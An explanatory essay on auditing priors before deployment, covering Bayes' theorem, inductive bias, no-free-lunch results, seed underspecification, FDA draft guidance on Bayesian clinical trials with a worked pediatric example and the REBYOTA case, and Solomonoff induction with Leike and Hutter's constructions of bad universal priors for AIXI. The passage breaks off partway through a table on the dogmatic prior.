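# Auditing an AI system's priors before deployment

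## What a prior is, and what it means to audit one

In statistics and machine learning, a prior is the set of probabilities that a learner gives to hypotheses before it sees the data at hand. The term comes from Bayesian statistics, where an analyst writes the prior down as a formula. A neural network usually has no such formula, but its designers' choices have a similar effect, because they determine in advance which patterns the network will learn easily and which it will hardly learn at all. Auditing a prior before deployment means finding it, working out what it implies for the system's behaviour, and checking that it suits the intended use. Drug regulators already review the priors of some clinical trials in this way, but it is less clear what a reviewer would examine in a large neural network.

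### Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem is the rule for combining a prior with data. For a hypothesis H and data D it reads:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here P(H) is the prior probability of the hypothesis. P(D | H), the likelihood, is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and P(D) is the probability of the data averaged over all the hypotheses. P(H | D), the posterior, is the probability of the hypothesis given the data.

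Suppose that 1% of the pumps in a plant have a cracked seal. A sensor raises an alarm for 90% of cracked seals and 5% of sound ones. The probability of a true alarm is 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009, and the probability of a false alarm is 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495. After one alarm, the posterior probability of a crack is therefore 0.009 / 0.0585, or about 15%. An engineer who starts with a prior of 20%, perhaps because the pumps are old, gets a posterior of 82% from the same alarm.

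More data narrows the gap. If the sensor's errors are independent, a second alarm raises the two posteriors to 77% and 99%, and a third raises them to 98% and 99.9%. But a prior of exactly zero stays at zero, no matter how many alarms sound.

### Inductive bias

Many learning systems never compute a posterior, so the broader term "inductive bias" is useful. It means whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) traces the idea to a 1980 paper by Mitchell, who defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond consistency with the training examples. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a learner is told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and asked for another valid string. Two learners might give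 different answers that both fit the example. One might offer "3,4 -> 5", reasoning along the number line, and the other might offer "3,4 -> 3", assuming that valid strings share characters with the example.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an arithmetic example of how wide the choice is. It takes an unknown function f on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19. Given that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, the task is to predict f(0). The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which gives 0. But f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits, since the added product is zero at all three observed points, and it gives 9. In all, 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the observations, and they divide evenly among the 19 possible values of f(0).

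Learning theory gives a reason to prefer a small family of functions, but no reason to pick the straight lines over another family of the same size. Small families are safer against overfitting, which means fitting the sample closely and new data badly. This setting has only 361 straight lines, compared with 130,321 functions in the family of cubics. But Ebtekar and colleagues construct another family of exactly 361 functions, all beginning x³ − 4x², that contains the rival rule.

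A uniform prior doesn't avoid the problem either. A Bayesian who gives every function the same probability will, after the three observations, still give each value of f(0) a probability of 1/19. This prior makes a very strong assumption, even though it appears to make none, because it treats the observed points as giving no information about the others.

### No free lunch

The general result behind these examples is the no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in several versions in the 1990s. It says that no learner does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain it with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. A learner that has tasted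 six kinds must predict whether each of the other two is tasty, so there are four possible answers. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both kinds right under one of these answers, one kind right under two, and neither right under one, so its average error is one half.

The theorem does not show that all learning methods are equally good in practice, because it depends on weighting every labeling equally, which amounts to assuming a world in which learning is impossible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no reason to grant this assumption and defend a weaker claim that does not need it: for any learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it fails and another learner succeeds. This is enough to show that every such learner has an inductive bias.

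One broad bias can serve many problems, provided that it matches them, so not every problem needs its own specialised learner. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real datasets are far more compressible than random ones, and that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as flight delays and advertising clicks into images and gave them to networks built for vision. The networks still generalized, although the tables have no spatial structure. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives a formula in which a learner's performance depends on how well its assumptions match the distribution of problems it meets. When the match is poor, a biased learner can do worse than an unbiased one, as *AI Biases as Asymmetries* points out.

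Experience can supply only part of the right bias, so a learner has to start with some. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, proved that a learner can pick up a useful set of hypotheses from many related tasks, but the guarantee covers only new tasks from the same environment. For tasks in general, Ebtekar and colleagues apply the counting argument to whole problems, treating past problems as the data and the next problem as the thing to predict. Every possible next problem is consistent with the past ones. They extend the point to evolution with a toy population in which each creature is born with a fixed function and survives only if it answers correctly. When the initial population is a uniform sample of all functions, the survivors of three days of selection do no better than chance on the fourth.

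### Where priors matter most

In the pump example, the two engineers disagreed most after a single alarm, when they had little data. Priors generally matter more when data is scarce. According to *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), smaller training samples and more complex problems call for stronger inductive bias. But a strong bias can be wrong, and in simple cases one can calculate when it starts to do harm.

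Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, give the formula for regression, in which an analyst estimates how much each feature contributes to an outcome. Let σ² be the variance of the noise, τ² the variance of the prior, and δ the distance between the prior's centre and the true value. With uncorrelated features, an informative prior beats a flat one on average at every sample size if δ² is at most 2τ². Otherwise it wins only up to

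n* = σ² / (δ² − 2τ²)

cases. With σ² = 1, τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, the crossover falls at about 14 cases. Up to that point the prior's steadying effect is worth more than its error, and afterwards the error costs more. The difficulty for a reviewer is that δ depends on the true value, which nobody knows in advance.

Zou and Liu also tested priors they obtained by asking language models for a mean and a standard deviation for each coefficient. On breast cancer data, a prior from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cut the log-loss, a penalty on confident wrong predictions, from 0.279 to 0.247 with 20 cases. The gain was gone by 80 cases. On 18 outside problems they selected by rule, the elicited priors helped on six and hurt on four.

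Distribution shift, where the data in use differ from the training data, is a separate difficulty because a large training set does not remove it. Hypotheses that fit the training data equally well may disagree on the new data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The classifiers performed almost equally well on the standard test, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Scores on the standard test did not reliably predict which classifiers would do better on the pixelated pictures.

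The group found something similar in a medical system for detecting diabetic eye disease. Two networks with almost identical calibration on four familiar camera types differed markedly on a fifth that was absent from training. An ordinary held-out test, drawn from the same source as the training data, is therefore weak evidence about inductive bias.

Later work suggests that the size of the effect varies. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that language models trained from different seeds first become more alike and then diverge. Larger models later converge again, but smaller ones never do. Choosing the best seed is an unreliable remedy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared the extent to which networks' outputs can be proven to stay the same under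 small changes to the input. Seeds that did well on one test set of handwritten digits also did well on another, with correlations of at least 96.6%, but for images of frost on Mars the correlation fell as low as 31.1%.

### Explicit and implicit priors

An explicit prior is one that people can read, such as a formula, a program or a text. Bayesian methods require one because, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald note, the output of a Bayesian algorithm is undefined until someone specifies the prior. Some analysts choose a prior to express what they believe, but according to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, most practitioners also weigh convenience and worst-case behaviour. A written prior, such as the common default of a bell curve centred on zero, may therefore not fully reflect its author's beliefs, so a reviewer also needs to know why the author chose it.

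An implicit prior exists only as the combined effect of architecture, initialization, training method and earlier data, so an architecture diagram alone would not reveal it. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026), in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, list many places where bias enters a physics model, including the loss function, data filtering, penalties on large weights and the learning rate. Some of these choices strictly limit the possible solutions, while others only favor certain kinds. Griffiths and colleagues argue that pretraining, the initial training of a model on a large general corpus, can leave a network with entirely different inductive biases from one trained from scratch.

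One system can have both kinds of prior. The priors that Zou and Liu collected are explicit, since anyone can read the means and standard deviations, but they came from a language model whose own assumptions are implicit. When the researchers hid the feature names, Claude returned the same uninformative default every time, so the useful content had come from what the model associated with the names.

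### Three audit questions

An auditor can ask whether any given prior is stated explicitly anywhere, whether people can work out what it implies for the system's behaviour, and whether there is evidence that it suits the setting where the system will be used.

A developer can fully disclose a training run without stating the model's prior. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) released a language model with its pretraining data, code and every intermediate checkpoint. Anyone can replay a single training step on ordinary hardware and compare the result, bit for bit, with the published one. This gives strong protection against hidden data or tampering and establishes what went into the model. But it leaves the reader with a very large amount of material and no statement of which hypotheses that material favours.

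The effects of a prior can be hard to see even when the prior is short enough to read in full. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) changed the bias of small language models by replacing their activation functions, the simple curves that a network applies to its internal signals, with two curves of 64 numbers each. Curves tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard ones on ordinary language and code, while curves tuned on language still worked tolerably for mathematics. All 128 numbers would fit on a page, but the researchers learned their effects by training more than 6,000 models.

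Deliberate design does not guarantee clarity. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) examines MEMIT, a method for rewriting facts stored in a language model. MEMIT's designers meant it to update one relation of one subject, but its constraint also permits a cruder rule, under which the model gives the new answer whenever the subject appears. A number can also measure something different from what it appears to. Zou and Liu traced much of the error in their elicited priors to the language models giving each feature's effect alone, when the regression needed its effect with the other features held fixed.

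Statisticians usually reveal such things with a prior predictive check. They simulate data from the prior alone and judge whether the results are plausible. If a prior on a drug's effect generates patients with impossible blood pressures, they can tell without any trial data that something is wrong with the prior.

Evidence that a prior is suitable must come from outside the prior. Grosso and colleagues describe a general move in machine learning from guarantees by design to checks after training, because developers can seldom prove statistical properties of very large models. But *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues that any procedure for judging whether assumptions are adequate must specify what to check and what counts as adequate, and so rests on further assumptions. Such checks therefore can't provide final certification, though they can still provide useful evidence.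 Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that real enquiries depend on specific local assumptions rather than on one grand assumption about nature. A reviewer can often test a local assumption even if the chain of justification never ends.

### Declared and undeclared priors

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exactness at Inference* that neural networks have priors too, rejecting the common objection that written priors build in the answer while a network simply learns from the data. A network with more parameters than data points has infinitely many weight settings that fit the training set exactly but disagree elsewhere. The architecture, the optimizer, the scale of the initial weights and the rule for when to stop training determine which setting is selected, so all of these are priors. The data cannot determine this because all the settings fit them equally well, and the network's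 capacity cannot either, since such networks can fit even randomly assigned labels perfectly.

On this view, every learner has a prior, but not every prior has been declared. A program-learning system works from a vocabulary of primitives, such as "next to" or "count", which people can read, dispute and replace. A network trained by gradient descent has just as much of a prior, but there is "no single object to point at".

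The argument is sound but limited, and the no-free-lunch results support it. However, Rocha and colleagues build systems with declared priors themselves, and declaring a prior only gives a reviewer something to read. Ten primitives allow 100,000 different five-step programs, and twenty allow 3.2 million. A reviewer can check twenty definitions in an afternoon and still not know which programs the system will choose.

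A system can also learn its vocabulary from experience, so the designer doesn't have to write it. Rocha and colleagues concede that this does not remove the choice. A learned vocabulary depends on the tasks that produced it, so whoever selects the tasks still influences the vocabulary. An auditor would then have to examine the collection of tasks as well as the vocabulary.

Declared priors limit expressiveness, the range of hypotheses to which a prior gives enough weight for the learner to find them, because designers can supply only the structure they know about. Grosso and colleagues note, for example, that a physics model that strictly enforces a known symmetry cannot discover a phenomenon that violates it. The history of machine learning is consistent with this. As Ebtekar and colleagues recount, vision systems with little built-in structure overtook those with hand-made features, then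 were largely displaced by methods with still less structure. But restricting the hypotheses can also reduce the amount of data a learner needs. Rocha and colleagues report that logic-based learners often find correct programs from tens or hundreds of examples where networks need far more, although the search is harder.

Expressiveness trades off against vettability, which is how far human reviewers, with realistic time and help, can check a prior. A narrow prior in familiar terms is easier to vet but more likely to leave out the truth. How much of one a developer must give up to gain the other is an open question, and the answer may differ between a clinical trial with a single unknown effect and a language model trained on trillions of words.

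## A prior reviewed by a drug regulator

The clinical trial is the easier of these two cases, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has described in detail how it wants companies to defend a prior. Its draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), covers trials whose main result comes from a Bayesian analysis. FDA announced the draft on 12 January 2026 and asked for comments by 13 March. It still appears to be a draft, since CITI Program's *Navigating the FDA Bayesian Draft Guidance* reports that FDA scheduled an October session on "the draft guidance". Even the final version will not bind companies, which may propose other methods.

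Much of the guidance concerns informative priors, which carry results from earlier studies into a new trial. Statisticians call this "borrowing". Companies have proposed it most often for children and for rare diseases, where there may be too few patients for a large trial.

### What FDA asks for

FDA wants the company to write the full prior into the trial protocol and justify it before the trial begins. The company should also set its rules for choosing sources before it searches for studies. It should list the studies it left out, explain why, and include evidence that casts doubt on the drug. These steps make it harder to build a prior from the most favorable results. FDA adds that choosing the borrowing method before the company sees the results it will borrow can help.

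Reviewers then have to judge whether the earlier data are relevant. They check whether the patients, treatment conditions and measured outcome were similar, and whether standard care has changed since. FDA generally prefers data from randomized comparisons, because borrowing from a historical control group requires more assumptions. It also prefers individual patient records to published averages, because analysts can use the records to adjust for differences between the earlier and current patients.

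This judgment is partly medical. For two diabetes drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin, FDA reviewers accepted adult data in supporting analyses for children. They reasoned that type 2 diabetes has a similar underlying mechanism in both groups, although it progresses differently. *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the American Academy of Pediatrics has asked for finer distinctions. The Academy suggests that adult data may be more relevant to adolescents, or to children who weigh more than 40 kg, than to younger and smaller children.

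### An example with 20 children

Suppose 60 of 100 adults responded to a drug, and a company then tested it in 20 children, 6 of whom responded.

*Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) gives the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. The prior is a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), in which a and b act as counts of imagined responders and non-responders. Its mean is a / (a + b). If y of n new patients respond, the posterior is Beta(a + y, b + n − y), so updating only adds the new counts to the old ones.

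With full borrowing, the adult results give a prior of Beta(60, 40). The posterior is Beta(66, 54), with a mean of 0.55, even though only 30% of the children responded. If the company discounts the adult data to a tenth of their weight, the prior becomes Beta(6, 4) and the posterior mean is 0.40. A flat prior, Beta(1, 1), gives 0.32.

The sum a + b is the prior effective sample size, which expresses the strength of the prior as a number of patients. Here the full prior is equivalent to 100 patients, five times the size of the trial. In more complicated models, this number can be calculated in several ways and can vary with the outcome, so FDA asks for its average and maximum over the whole range of plausible outcomes. The effective sample size can exceed the number of patients in the earlier study if outcomes vary more in the new population.

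### Operating characteristics

A company also has to say in advance what would count as success. In a Bayesian trial the rule usually has the form Pr(d > a) > c, where d is the size of the effect, a is the smallest effect that matters and c is the required probability. Suppose that in the example the company will declare success if the probability that more than 40% of children respond exceeds 97.5%. The operating characteristics of the trial are the rates at which this rule would lead to right and wrong conclusions. For a design this simple, one can calculate them exactly:

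| Prior | Effective sample size | Posterior mean after 6 of 20 | Responders needed for success | Chance of success if the true rate is 40% | Chance of success if the true rate is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full borrowing, Beta(60, 40) | 100 | 0.55 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Discounted to a tenth, Beta(6, 4) | 10 | 0.40 | 12 | 5.7% | 60% |
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 2 | 0.32 | 13 | 2.1% | 42% |

With full borrowing, the trial cannot fail, because even if none of the 20 children responded, the posterior probability that the response rate exceeds 40% would be 98.6%. The FDA warns that undiscounted adult data would often overwhelm the children's results in pediatric trials. The discounted prior is much safer. Compared with the flat prior, it makes a true success more likely but also raises the chance of a false success from 2.1% to 5.7%.

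For more complicated designs, the company simulates thousands of trials. FDA accepts two approaches. The traditional one limits the chance of a false positive, usually to 2.5%, when the drug has no effect. The alternative, which the company and FDA must agree on, averages performance over a range of possible effects. It requires a "design prior", from which the simulation draws the true effect, and an "analysis prior", which the company will use to analyze the results. FDA recommends trying several design priors, including pessimistic ones. If the chance of a wrong decision stays low even when the two priors differ, the company has a good argument that its conclusions do not depend on its analysis prior being correct.

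The statistician Frank Harrell has welcomed the alternative. According to *Implications of the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance* (2026), on his website, FDA has never before proposed purely Bayesian operating characteristics. Ji notes that Harrell thinks tying Bayesian decisions to traditional error rates causes confusion, because decision-makers need to know the probability that the drug works given the results they have.

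FDA also advises against using the false positive rate to measure how much a prior borrows. Its reasoning is that a company borrowing evidence of a benefit has already assumed the evidence is relevant, so it makes little sense to judge the prior by assuming there is no benefit. This is reasonable if one accepts the prior, but a reviewer may still be deciding whether to accept it. In the example, the false positive rate of 100% is the clearest sign that something is wrong. FDA does allow this kind of test, because it asks companies to include the case of no effect when they simulate conflicts between the prior and the data.

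### Prior predictive checks

The FDA points out that a "noninformative" prior, which appears to assume very little, may become informative when an analyst transforms the parameter. For instance, if every response rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the chance that two given patients both respond is not uniformly distributed, and has a 50% probability of being below 25%.

Larger distortions can arise when a model uses log-odds, a scale on which zero corresponds to a response rate of 50%. An analyst who wanted to assume little might choose a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. This puts about 65% of the probability on response rates below 1% or above 99%, which few doctors would expect of any drug.

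A prior predictive check can reveal such problems. The analyst repeatedly draws a parameter value from the prior and simulates a dataset with it, and experts in the subject then judge the simulated datasets. With the log-odds prior above, either all or none of the patients would respond in nearly three quarters of simulated 20-patient trials. A clinician could reject the prior from these results without knowing what log-odds are.

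Andrew Gelman and colleagues recommend these checks in *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), which FDA cites. Analysts can revise the prior before they have seen any results, so they don't use the same data twice. The paper also shows that the check becomes more important as a model grows. Suppose a model adds up the effects of several yes-or-no features, coded as +1 and −1, and each effect has a normal prior on the log-odds scale with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. With four features, about 2% of the prior probability lies on response rates below 1% or above 99%. With 100 features, the figure is 65%, but reading the priors one at a time would not reveal this because each feature's prior is the same as before. Researchers have since run the same kind of check on neural networks, which have far more parameters.

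### Conflict between the prior and the data

Once the results arrive, analysts can compare them with what the prior predicted. If the two are notably inconsistent, FDA calls this a prior-data conflict. In the example, the full adult prior predicts 12 responders among the 20 children, with a standard deviation of about 2.4. The actual number, 6, is about 2.5 standard deviations lower. If the prior were right, a result of 6 or fewer would occur in only about 1.2% of trials, so there is good reason to think the adult data do not apply.

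The test has limits. The discounted prior also predicts 12 responders, but with a standard deviation of 3.6, so the same result is only 1.7 standard deviations away. A vaguer prior is harder to contradict, so passing the test is weaker evidence for it. Small trials can also miss a real conflict. If 9 children had responded, the result would have been only 1.3 standard deviations below the full prior's prediction, even though their 45% response rate is well short of the adults' 60%.

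A reviewer cannot run this test before the trial. FDA instead asks in advance for a simulation of how the analysis would behave under various degrees of conflict. It also asks the company to plan sensitivity analyses, which repeat the calculation with other reasonable priors. The three posterior means in the example amount to a simple sensitivity analysis. They range from 0.32 to 0.55, so any conclusion about the drug would depend heavily on how relevant the adult data are.

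### How to discount

Most methods for weakening a prior are either static or dynamic. Static methods fix in advance how much to borrow from the old data, while dynamic methods borrow less when the new data look different.

The power prior raises the contribution of the earlier data to a power between 0 and 1, which for simple counts means multiplying them by that number. A power of 0.1 turns the adult counts of 60 and 40 into 6 and 4, as in the example. A reviewer has only one number to consider, and it is easy to interpret because each adult counts for a tenth of a child. But the method is static, so the weight stays at a tenth no matter how the children respond.

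A mixture prior is dynamic. It combines priors, such as the full adult prior and a flat one, and gives each a starting weight. Bayes' theorem then shifts weight towards the prior that better predicted the results. If the two start with equal weight and 12 of the 20 children respond, the weight on the adult prior rises to 77%. If only 6 respond, it falls to 15%, and the posterior mean is 0.35. FDA notes that one can interpret the starting weight as the probability that the earlier data apply, but that the weight is difficult to choose. With a starting weight of 90% on the adult prior, the same 6 responders give a posterior mean of 0.46 instead of 0.35.

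Elastic priors are even more flexible. The analyst chooses a measure of how well the old and new data agree, then a function that converts this into a degree of borrowing between 0 and 1. The function can stop borrowing abruptly at a small difference between the datasets, or reduce it gradually as the difference becomes large. But the FDA notes that "this flexibility may make it harder to justify a particular choice of function".

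This is a small example of the trade-off between expressiveness and vettability. An elastic prior can be adapted to almost any view of how borrowing should decline, but the company then has to explain why it chose a particular curve. A power prior is easier to defend but gives less protection if the adult data prove misleading. FDA does not prefer one method in general, but it does ask for comparisons between a complex design and simpler alternatives, so reviewers can at least see what the extra flexibility gains.

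### Expert elicitation

A company cannot determine from adult trial data how similar children are to adults, so FDA suggests that a formal expert elicitation may sometimes help it decide how much to borrow from those data. The agency asks companies to consult it first and to fix the procedure in advance. It cites *Uncertain Judgements* (2006), a book by Anthony O'Hagan and colleagues, for the method.

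In a typical exercise, a facilitator gives the experts the same evidence and asks each for a central estimate and a range. An analyst fits a distribution to the answers and shows the experts what it implies so they can correct it. Questions about observable quantities work best. In the example, pediatricians could say what share of children they expect to respond, but few could say whether the adult data deserve a weight of 1 or 0.1. The full prior puts a 90% probability on a response rate between 52% and 68%, and the discounted prior puts the same probability on a rate between 35% and 83%. If an expert finds the narrower range overconfident, that is a reason to discount the adult data.

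Elicitation also has weaknesses. People often give ranges that are too narrow, and experts who have read the same few papers may agree without independent grounds. The wording of the questions matters too, because a human expert could misunderstand which effect a regression needs as easily as Zou and Liu's language models did.

### REBYOTA

FDA has approved a treatment based on an analysis of this kind. REBYOTA, which consists of processed stool from screened donors, prevents the return of *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterial infection of the bowel. According to an FDA briefing document (2022), REBYOTA's developer, Rebiotix, originally planned two phase 3 trials of about 300 patients each. It had trouble enrolling patients because FDA was by then allowing doctors to use unapproved stool transplants. Rebiotix therefore proposed a single phase 3 trial and an analysis that would borrow data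 from its earlier phase 2 trial.

The analysis used a Bayesian hierarchical model, which treats the success rates in the two trials as related and borrows more information between trials when the rates are similar. The FDA and Rebiotix agreed on two thresholds for the probability that REBYOTA was better than a placebo. A probability above about 0.9993 would count as much as two successful trials, and a probability above about 0.975 would count as much as one successful trial.

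In the phase 3 trial, treatment succeeded in 126 of 177 patients on REBYOTA (71.2%) and 53 of 85 on placebo (62.4%). In phase 2, it succeeded in 25 of 39 (64.1%) and 19 of 43 (44.2%). Together, the two trials gave estimated success rates of 71% for REBYOTA and 57% for placebo, a difference of 13 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from 2 to 24. The probability that REBYOTA was superior was 0.991, which passed the lower threshold but not the higher one. FDA approved the product on 30 November 2022, according to its *REBYOTA* page.

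Without the borrowed data, a simple calculation from the phase 3 results with flat priors gives a probability of about 0.92, which is below both thresholds. Borrowing hardly changed the estimate for REBYOTA, but it lowered the estimate for placebo from 62% to 57%, which accounts for most of the increase in the estimated treatment effect.

That step is open to question because the two trials had different entry requirements. Patients generally needed at least two recurrences of the infection to enter the phase 2 trial, but one was enough for phase 3. Each recurrence makes another more likely, so the phase 2 placebo group may have done worse partly because its patients were at higher risk. FDA considered the trials similar enough to combine, but accepted a dynamic method because they were not identical.

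The review also uncovered mistakes and inconsistencies in the borrowed data. Rebiotix found that it had wrongly excluded six patients, who had been assigned to a group but never treated, from the dataset it used to design the analysis. FDA separately asked the company to define the patient groups the same way in both trials. The realigned analysis raised the probability from 0.986 to 0.991. A change made after the results are known weakens the protection of fixing the prior in advance, but this one did little harm because both versions passed the lower threshold and missed the higher one.

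### Why the method works here, and where it could fail

This kind of audit is practical because the prior is small and each part of it can be interpreted. In the example, the whole prior consists of two numbers, both counts of patients. Doctors can judge whether a 60% response rate is believable, and statisticians can repeat the calculation. In REBYOTA's case, people can still dispute whether the phase 2 placebo group is relevant because they can see exactly how the analysis used it.

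The intended use is also specific. The FDA approved REBYOTA for adults who have just taken antibiotics for a recurrent infection, so reviewers knew which patients the borrowed data had to resemble. They did not have to ask whether the prior would suit every possible patient or task.

The work is still considerable. FDA asks for simulation reports, computer code and, for some methods, even the random seeds. Al-Faruque reports that two industry groups, PhRMA and BIO, told FDA that such demands could discourage companies from using Bayesian methods. PhRMA was especially concerned about noninformative priors, which it said leave less to justify and check. The log-odds example suggests that these priors still need some checking, although a short simulation may be enough. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy added that companies can't always hand over raw data or algorithms.

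Even a thorough review can go wrong, most likely in judging relevance, because reviewers must decide whether old patients resemble new ones before seeing how the new ones respond. Simulations and sensitivity analyses cover only the possibilities someone thought to include. If every alternative prior draws on the same flawed study, their agreement is weak evidence that the prior is sound.

A company might choose a good prior and still model the data poorly, for example by treating patients at the same hospital as independent when they share doctors and infections. FDA also asks for checks of these modeling assumptions and of the algorithms that approximate the posterior, since the algorithms can miss parts of it.

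## Solomonoff's universal prior: short to state, hard to vet

A drug trial's prior concerns one unknown effect, so reviewers know what to compare it with. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every prediction problem at once. It gives some probability to every pattern a computer program can generate, and more to patterns that short programs generate. Solomonoff induction means predicting with this prior and updating by Bayes' theorem. No computer can do it exactly, but some researchers treat it as an ideal for real learning systems to approximate.

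The definition fits on one line, so an auditor can easily find the prior. Working out its implications is much harder, and researchers still disagree about them.

### Weighting programs by length

The definition relies on a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program and imitate any other computer. Suppose someone feeds it random bits by tossing a coin. The chance that the tosses spell out a particular program p is 2^(−|p|), where |p| is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program has a chance of 1 in 1,024, and a 20-bit program about 1 in a million. The prior probability of a string x is the sum of these chances over all the programs whose output begins with x:

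M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

The sum leaves out any program that is just another included program with useless bits added to the end. To predict the next bit, one compares M for the string followed by 0 with M for the string followed by 1.

Suppose the string so far is ten zeros. On some machine, the shortest program that prints zeros forever might take 12 bits, and the shortest one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones might take 22. Both fit the data. If they were the only candidates, the odds that the next bit is a zero would be 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1.

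The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far too few short programs to print every possible sequence.

No general method can compute K(x). A reviewer who has found a 500-bit program for a string can't rule out a shorter one, because some shorter programs will still be running and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever print the string. No general method can compute the prior M(x) either, and its predictions are even harder to calculate. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that one can approximate M(x) from below with estimates that never get worse. A prediction is a ratio of two such quantities, so its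 estimates can move away from the right answer before returning to it.

In exchange, the prior guarantees a limit on prediction mistakes. Suppose a program of K bits generates the data, and the predictor always chooses the likelier next bit. Each time the predictor is wrong, programs with at least half of the remaining weight are also wrong, and they drop out. The true program never drops out, and its starting weight is 2^(−K). The total weight can therefore halve at most K times, so the predictor makes at most K mistakes.

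### The invariance theorem

Program lengths depend on the machine, just as the length of a recipe depends on the language. The invariance theorem limits the difference. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The proof is short. A program written for V will run on U with a translator in front of it, so the complexity on U is at most the complexity on V plus the length of the translator. The same holds in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer translator.

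An extra 100 bits hardly matter when compressing a file of a billion bits, but the prior depends exponentially on length. A difference of 100 bits, about 13 characters of text, changes the prior odds by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰. Two hypotheses that are equally likely on one machine could have odds of 10³⁰ to 1 on another.

Data can overcome such odds. If each observation is twice as probable under the hypothesis with the lower prior as under the other, 100 observations cancel them. The guarantee above implies that a 100-bit handicap causes at most 100 extra mistakes, which may be tolerable if the mistakes do little harm and data is plentiful.

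The constant c depends on the choice of the two machines. Sterkenburg points out that for a given string, one can choose machines that make the difference in its complexity as large as one likes. For instance, one machine could have a very short built-in instruction for printing ten zeros followed by ones, so a predictor using that machine could expect a one after ten zeros. The theorem does not rule this machine out or give any reason to prefer the other machine.

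### AIXI and the indifference prior

A system that acts, unlike one that only predicts, may never collect the data that would correct it. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the standard theoretical model of an agent that acts on a universal prior. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It considers every computable environment (strictly, a slightly wider class), weights each by the prior, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less.

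In this setting, a prior is universal if it gives every such environment a positive weight, however small. This leaves a lot of freedom in choosing the weights, which Leike and Hutter (2015) used in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* to construct two priors that make AIXI behave badly.

The first is the indifference prior, for an agent that considers only a fixed number of steps, m, and has two possible actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter define a machine that treats the first m bits of every program as a key. Where the key has a 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the environment. All keys have equal weight, so both actions lead to the same mixture of outcomes at every step. AIXI therefore rates every way of behaving as equally good, and its behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

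Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural, since even its shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime. A reviewer could notice that.

### The dogmatic prior

The second construction, the dogmatic prior, can make AIXI follow almost any fixed policy, such as doing nothing. The policy must be computable, and following it must keep the expected reward from falling too close to zero.

Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary universal mixture of environments, ξ, and define a rigged environment, ν. As long as the agent follows the policy, ν behaves exactly like ξ. After the first departure from the policy, ν pays a reward of zero forever, an outcome they call hell. They then combine the two:

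ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Here ε is a small positive number. The new prior is still universal because it gives some weight to ξ, and therefore to every environment that ξ contains.

While the agent obeys, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it observes. Bayes' theorem therefore leaves their relative weights unchanged, at 1 to ε, after one step or a billion. With ε = 0.01, the weights are about 99% and 1%:

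| Environment | Weight while the agent obeys | Value of obeying | Value of deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigged, ν | 0.9901 | V | 0 |
| Ordinary, ξ | 0.0099 | V | at most 1 |
| Combined | 1 | V | at most 0.0099 |

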